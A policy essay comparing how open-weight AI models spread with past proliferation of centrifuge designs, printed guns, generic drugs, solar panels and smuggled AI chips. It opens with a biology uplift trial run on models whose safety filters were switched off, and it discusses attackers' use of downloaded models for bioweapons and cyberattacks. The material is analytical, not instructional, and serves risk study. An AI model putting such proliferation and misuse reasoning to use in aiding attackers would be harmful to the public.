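The trial tested skill but not access to materials. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory, supplies and ready-made DNA fragments, which someone working in secret would have to obtain without attracting attention. Participants also did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Even with everything supplied, 144 of the 153 participants failed to complete the core tasks, so materials were not the only obstacle. However, a determined attacker could study at home, ask others for help and take longer than eight weeks, none of which participants could do.

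The results can't be applied to later models. Participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes with DNA sequences could remove one of the main obstacles participants faced, and people are also getting better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

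For open models, the trial is most useful as a guide to what people could already download in 2026. How far open models lag in biology has not been measured. If the lag is similar to the four to ten months seen in general ability, open models about as good as those in the trial were available by mid-2026, and anyone could run them without the filters that had to be switched off for the trial.

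## Physical goods compared: centrifuges, printed guns, medicines, solar panels and chips

Most things that governments and companies tried to restrict in the past were objects that somebody had to make, so they spread more like laboratory skills than like files. Anyone with enough disk space can copy an AI model in a few hours, but most of the novices in the biology trial did not finish their laboratory work in eight weeks.

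Uranium centrifuges, printed guns, generic medicines, solar panels and AI chips differ in what information got out, how much each additional unit costs, what skill and materials makers need, whether authorities can detect and stop production, and how long the spread took.

### Centrifuges and what drawings leave out

Gas centrifuges enrich uranium, meaning they raise the share of the one form of the metal that can sustain a chain reaction. They can make both the lightly enriched uranium used in power stations and the highly enriched uranium used in bombs.

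In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch company that supplied Urenco, an enrichment business owned by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He saw secret centrifuge designs and translated some of them. In December 1975 he went home with copies of the designs and a list of the companies that made the parts. Pakistan enriched its first small amount of uranium in 1978 and was producing weapons-grade material by the early 1980s.

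Pakistan needed about six years, even though it had much more than drawings. Khan had spent more than three years among people who built centrifuges, his government made the project a priority, and European companies were still free to sell many of the parts.

Libya had the designs but few of the other advantages. From 1997 it bought 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more from Khan's smuggling network. It also ordered 10,000 machines of a more advanced type and received documents on building a bomb. It reportedly paid up to $100 million. When Libya gave up the programme in December 2003, it had tested only a few small groups of centrifuges and enriched no uranium.

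Lack of skill was only one reason Libya's centrifuge program failed. Important parts for the advanced machines never arrived, American and European authorities intercepted a ship carrying other parts in October 2003, and Libya's government wanted an end to sanctions. With more time, the program might have succeeded. Iran bought designs from the same network in 1987 and announced in 2006 that it had enriched uranium.

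Sociologists of science attribute part of such delays to tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. People mostly learn it by practice and by working with those who have it. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition by Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who contrast it with explicit knowledge, the "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols". People can copy explicit knowledge in documents or computer files.

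In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use the history of nuclear weapons and designers' recollections to argue that bomb design depends on tacit knowledge. They conclude that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing than copying them.

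One of their examples is the American bomb project, where physicists at first expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, even advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

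In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory in the United States asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public literature. Within about three years they had a design that experts thought would work, but they never had to build it. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives an "incomplete list" of what a country needs besides a design, including processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions able to manage a large construction project.

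Copying other weapons may also have become harder. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, compare Imperial Germany, which soon built battleships to match Britain's Dreadnought, with modern China, which struggled to match American fighter jets. They argue that weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves time or money. Mansfield's imitators, who copied much simpler products, saved about a third of the cost.

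Jet engines are one of their main examples. They wrote in The Washington Post that China had failed to produce the reliable, powerful engines its newest fighters needed, because tiny deviations in the parts can ruin an engine. They also reported that engineers on the F-117, an American stealth aircraft, estimated that the last 10 percent of the work accounted for 40 percent of the cost. A spy who stole the plans would still have to pay for much of that last stage.

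Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) published a response to the argument in *Correspondence*. The engine example is also out of date, because China has since fitted Chinese engines to its J-20 stealth fighter. A country with enough money and engineers can evidently make up for what stolen plans leave out, though the J-20 doesn't show that copying was cheap.

Trained AI models don't fit easily into the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. A model acquires its skill by practice, and nobody can write that skill down as a set of rules. Yet all of it is in the weights, which people can copy like any other computer file. Khan could not copy the skill of Urenco's best engineers this way, so Libya still had much to learn.

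### Printed guns: a file that spread faster than the object

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol that people with a 3D printer could make almost entirely from plastic. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days. The US State Department then told the group to take them down because publishing them might break arms export rules. The group complied, but other people had already put copies on file-sharing sites.

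Guns did not multiply nearly that fast. Police in the Australian state of New South Wales printed two Liberators on a machine that cost A$1,700. Each took about 27 hours and A$35 of plastic, and one burst when the police fired it. At that rate, one machine would need more than 300 years of continuous work to print 100,000 guns, and 1,000 machines would need almost four months. The owners would also need ammunition, which does not come with the file and which many countries control.

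Authorities couldn't recall the files, but they could act against the people who made the guns. In 2014 Japanese police arrested a man who had shown off printed guns in online videos. A more careful maker would have been harder to find, because home printers attract no attention and most people use them for harmless things.

Printed guns became more useful over the following years as hobbyists shared better designs and printers became cheaper. After Myanmar's 2021 military coup, some rebels there fought with printed guns that could fire repeatedly. The first file had been public for about eight years before printed guns had a visible role in a war.

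An open-weight model is closer to a finished product than the Liberator files, which only specify the shape to print. Once the weights are running on suitable chips, the model can write the software attack or the phishing email. The Liberator files are more like the laboratory advice an AI model gave the novices, who still had to do most of the work.

### Generic medicines: public knowledge and delayed competition

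A medicine's patent discloses what the drug is, so the information is usually public long before the price falls. When the patent's exclusivity ends, other companies can sell generics, which are copies with the same active ingredient. They normally have to show that their version is equivalent to the original but don't have to repeat its large clinical trials, so they avoid most of the first-copy cost.

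The price then depends heavily on how many companies enter. In *Generic Competition and Drug Prices* (2019), Conrad and Lutter of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) studied 181 products that first faced generic competition between 2015 and 2017. They compared the generic price each month with the brand's price in the three months before the first generic arrived. They made this comparison separately for the prices manufacturers received and the prices on pharmacies' invoices, which include wholesalers' markups.

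| Generic producers | Median manufacturer's price, as a share of the brand's | Median invoice price, as a share of the brand's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 70% |
| 2 | 47% | 56% |
| 3 | 32% | 45% |
| 4 | 21% | 27% |
| 6 | 6% | 10% |
| 10 or more | 1% | 2% |

A single competitor therefore has a limited effect on the price, which approaches the cost of production only after many have entered. In the study, 61 percent of the monthly observations had only one or two generic producers, so most drugs had not reached that stage.

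The table also overstates the effect of an extra competitor. Companies choose which markets to enter, so a drug with ten producers is probably widely used and cheap to make. Conrad and Lutter left out hospital sales and some rebates, and they warn that a longer study would include more small markets that never attract many competitors.

Another US government study, ASPE's *Analysis of New Generic Markets* (2025), used Medicare data from 2007 to 2022 and found that prices fell 20 percent with about three competitors, compared with 55 to 68 percent in the FDA study. With ten or more competitors, prices had fallen 70 to 80 percent three years after the first generic entered the market. The two studies cover different drugs and measure prices at different points between factory and patient, which may explain part of the gap. In both studies, prices keep falling as more producers enter.

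Publishing a model's weights lets competitors host it, much as the end of a drug's patent lets competitors make generic versions. Unlike generic producers, hosts need neither a factory nor official approval. Regulators can inspect and close a medicine factory, which they can't do to someone who runs a model privately.

### Solar panels and Wright's law

Solar panels show that a physical good can take decades to become cheap even when nobody keeps the basic idea secret. Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954. Adjusted for inflation, panels still cost roughly $100 per watt of capacity in the mid-1970s and fell to about 40 cents only around 2019.

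Economists often describe such declines with Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer who published the pattern for aeroplanes in 1936. It relates the price to the total number of units that producers have ever made:

P = P₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−b)

Here P₀ is the price at a cumulative output of Q₀, and P is the price once cumulative output has grown to Q. The exponent b measures how fast producers learn. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the price by 2^(−b). Over the long run, the price of solar panels has fallen about 20 percent per doubling, so 2^(−b) is about 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

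Suppose a panel costs $1.00 per watt when the industry has made 1 million panels. At 2 million the price is $0.80, at 4 million $0.64 and at 8 million $0.51. A tenfold fall takes about 10.3 doublings, or nearly 1,300 times the original cumulative output. If cumulative output doubles every two years, the fall takes more than 20 years.

The law describes the fall in solar panel prices better than it explains it. Panels became cheaper partly because manufacturers gained experience, but also because of government subsidies, research, cheaper silicon and larger factories. Output also rose steadily for decades, so it is hard to tell from the data which improvements came from making more panels and which would have come with time anyway.

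Copying a file doesn't require production experience to become cheap. Sending Kimi K3, which is 1.56 terabytes, takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection, and the thousandth copy costs no more than the first. If everyone who had the file sent it to one new person every three and a half hours, and each recipient had a disk to store it on, one copy would become a million after 20 doublings, or about three days. A solar industry that doubled its cumulative output every two years would take 40 years to double it 20 times.

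Running the model is more like making solar panels, because chip makers and the engineers who serve models improve with practice. But the price of using AI has fallen much faster. Solar panels took more than 40 years to become about 250 times cheaper, while the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell by a slightly larger factor in 23 months. One reason is that developers can put a new model on existing chips, whereas a cheaper panel design doesn't improve panels that are already installed.

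### Smuggled chips

Advanced AI chips are hard to make but fairly easy to move. Only a few factories can produce them, so stealing a design would help most countries very little. The United States therefore concentrates on where the finished chips go. Since 2022 it has required a licence to export the most powerful ones and has refused licences for China by default, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026).

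Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had taken chips into China with the computing power of 660,000 H100s, about a third of the country's total AI computing power. That figure is the median estimate, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The researchers estimated the total in two ways. They first added up public allegations about chips that had left legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this figure for allegations that might be false and increased it for undetected smuggling, assuming that authorities and journalists had detected between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. They then multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold, which gave about 700,000. The two estimates are fairly close, but both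 depend on guesses about unobserved smuggling.

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the listed allegations. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that reportedly imported about 50,000 more chips than its data centres contain. Few of these allegations have been tested in court.

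Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. For 2024 alone, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a median of about 140,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more of the newest chips. It estimates that they moved about three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024.

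Buyers in China pay a premium for restricted chips, and that premium grew quickly in 2026. The B300 is among Nvidia's most powerful chips, and companies usually buy it in eight-chip servers. The table shows sellers' asking prices in China for one server.

| Date | Price in China | US price in the same report | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 (B200, an older chip) | 3–3.5 million yuan | Not given | About 1.5 | Tom's Hardware |
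| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | $500,000 | About 1.1 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan | $550,000 | About 1.8 | The Standard |
| Mid-2026 | Over 8 million yuan | $400,000 | About 2.8 | Thubron |
| October 2026 | Over 17 million yuan | $550,000 | More than 4 | Caijing |
| Late November 2026 | 22 million yuan | $770,000–1.2 million | 2.5 to 4 | Freedom Bunker |
| Late November 2026 | $3–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | 5 to 6 | Tom's Hardware |

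The figures for 2025 and April 2026 come from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* and The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. The mid-2026 price comes from the Financial Times, as relayed in Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, and the October price comes from the Chinese magazine Caijing's *倒卖B300* (2026). The two late-November reports are Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), which relays the South China Morning Post, and Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, which relays the Washington Post.

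Those two reports nearly agree on the price in China, so their ratios differ mainly because they use different American prices. The rise in the Chinese asking price, from 4 million to 22 million yuan in about a year, is therefore more reliable than any single ratio.

Advertised prices, however, don't show that servers are actually being sold. Caijing followed a middleman who went to Shenzhen, the centre of the trade, to find B300 servers. One evening he joined 40 or 50 people outside a hotel where a server owner was supposedly staying, and everyone he asked was another middleman. After two months he had not completed any deals. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* also warns that many sellers may be middlemen or scammers.

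Enforcement explains part of the rise. Prices jumped after American prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder in March 2026, according to The Standard's sources. Authorities also imposed nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology in the year to May 2026, by Fortune's count, though at least four-fifths of that came from cases about manufacturing equipment and design software rather than finished chips.

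Demand also rose. Three Chinese developers reported that people were using six or seven times as many tokens in February and March 2026 as in December. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that a Chinese customs freeze on approved chips held up some legal supplies, and that servers with five-year-old A100 chips roughly tripled in price. Old chips normally lose value, so buyers were evidently short of computing power of every kind.

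Many Chinese companies avoided the trade by renting chips abroad. According to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026), the export rules restricted where chips could be sent but not who could use them, so a customer in Shenzhen could legally log in to a data centre in Malaysia. A White House adviser said that Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

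In November 2026 the United States also began requiring data centres to get its approval before giving Chinese AI companies access to large groups of advanced chips. Nvidia then told its partners to stop shipping servers to four countries in Southeast Asia.

### Why the chip gets dearer and the file stays free

The November rule raised rents for B300s in China and lowered them in the United States. Chinese rents rose by almost 10 percent in the second half of November. US rents fell by about 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19, according to Freedom Bunker. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s went on sale after the rule. Operators who had planned to serve Chinese customers had more chips than they needed.

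A hypothetical example shows how scarcity sets the price of smuggled servers in China. Ten companies each want one server. One would pay up to $10 million, the next $9 million, and so on down to $1 million. Each server can go to only one company, so they have to outbid one another. If smugglers bring in eight servers, they can sell them all for $3 million each. If a crackdown leaves only three, the price can rise to $8 million.

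A model file is nonrival, so once one company has a copy, all ten can have it and nobody has a reason to pay $8 million. A restriction can delay the first copy or make it expensive, but it can't make later copies scarce. This is why Chinese and American users can both download Kimi K3 for free but pay very different prices for the chips to run it.

Chips can become the main expense for anyone hosting such a model in China. Umans runs Kimi K3 on 16 B300s, or two servers, which would cost about $1.1 million in the United States at $550,000 per server. At the November price in China, they would cost $6 million. Over four years of constant use, that is $10.70 per chip-hour in China, compared with $1.96 in the United States, before electricity and staff.

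The tokens would still be cheap. SemiAnalysis's highest estimate for Kimi K3, 18 cents per million tokens, was based on $2.60 per chip-hour. At $10.70 per chip-hour and the same speed, the estimate would be about 74 cents. That premium matters to a company that trains new models or serves millions of customers, but hardly to an attacker who needs a few million tokens. Attackers outside China don't have to pay it.

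| Good | What got out | Cost of a further unit | Skill and materials | Can authorities see and stop production? | Time to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium centrifuges | Designs, supplier lists and some parts | High, and a plant needs many | Specialist engineers, precision parts, uranium | Often, by watching purchases and shipments | Years to decades |
| Printed guns | Complete design files | About A$35 of plastic for a Liberator | A printer, some practice, ammunition | Seldom, unless the maker attracts attention | Files in days, more useful guns in years |
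| Generic medicines | The composition, published in patents | Often a small fraction of the brand's price | Chemists, a factory, official approval | Yes | A few years after exclusivity ends |
| Solar panels | Published research and factory equipment | Falls about 20% per doubling of output | Large factories and refined silicon | Yes, but few governments want to stop it | Decades to become cheap |
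| AI chips | Finished chips, not the skill to make them | About $70,000 in the US, up to five or six times that in China | A handful of advanced factories | Production yes, resale only partly | Months from launch to illegal sale |
| Open-weight model | The finished model | A disk and an internet connection | Chips to run it, or a paid host | Not the copying; sometimes the use | Hours to days for the file |

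### Where the contrast weakens

A model file is useless without chips, so AI is partly a physical good. Chip controls can limit how many models a country trains and how many people it serves, but they do much less to stop a determined user there from running a particular model. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 466,000 chips were smuggled into China in two years. Holding Kimi K3's weights takes about 20 chips of the H100's size, so the smuggled chips alone could have run more than 20,000 copies of a model that large.

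Chips are also harder to police than centrifuges because thousands of companies have good reasons to buy AI chips. Few organisations have a lawful reason to buy enrichment equipment, so an unusual order is a warning. One broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia, but Epoch AI still counts them among the chips that reached China.

Physical goods can also spread quickly when the buyer doesn't have to make them and the seller has plenty. Pakistan needed about six years to turn stolen centrifuge designs into weapons-grade uranium, but in 2024 alone it imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels, equal to more than a third of the capacity of its existing power stations. Chinese manufacturers already knew how to make panels cheaply and were eager to sell them, so Pakistani households needed only money and someone to install them.

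Design files can be public or stolen for years without much effect. In the mid-2000s investigators found digital designs for a nuclear weapon on computers belonging to Swiss suppliers of Khan's network. Nobody can be sure they found every copy. As far as outsiders know, no country has built a bomb from those files, because whoever holds them still lacks the enriched uranium, the factories and the engineers.

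Dangerous AI capabilities differ in how much they depend on physical materials. Someone who wants to make a virus needs materials that no model can supply, so companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA could still stop some attackers after the weights of a dangerous biology model became available. A cyberattack takes place almost entirely on computers, so a hacker who downloads a model has no comparable supplier to get past.
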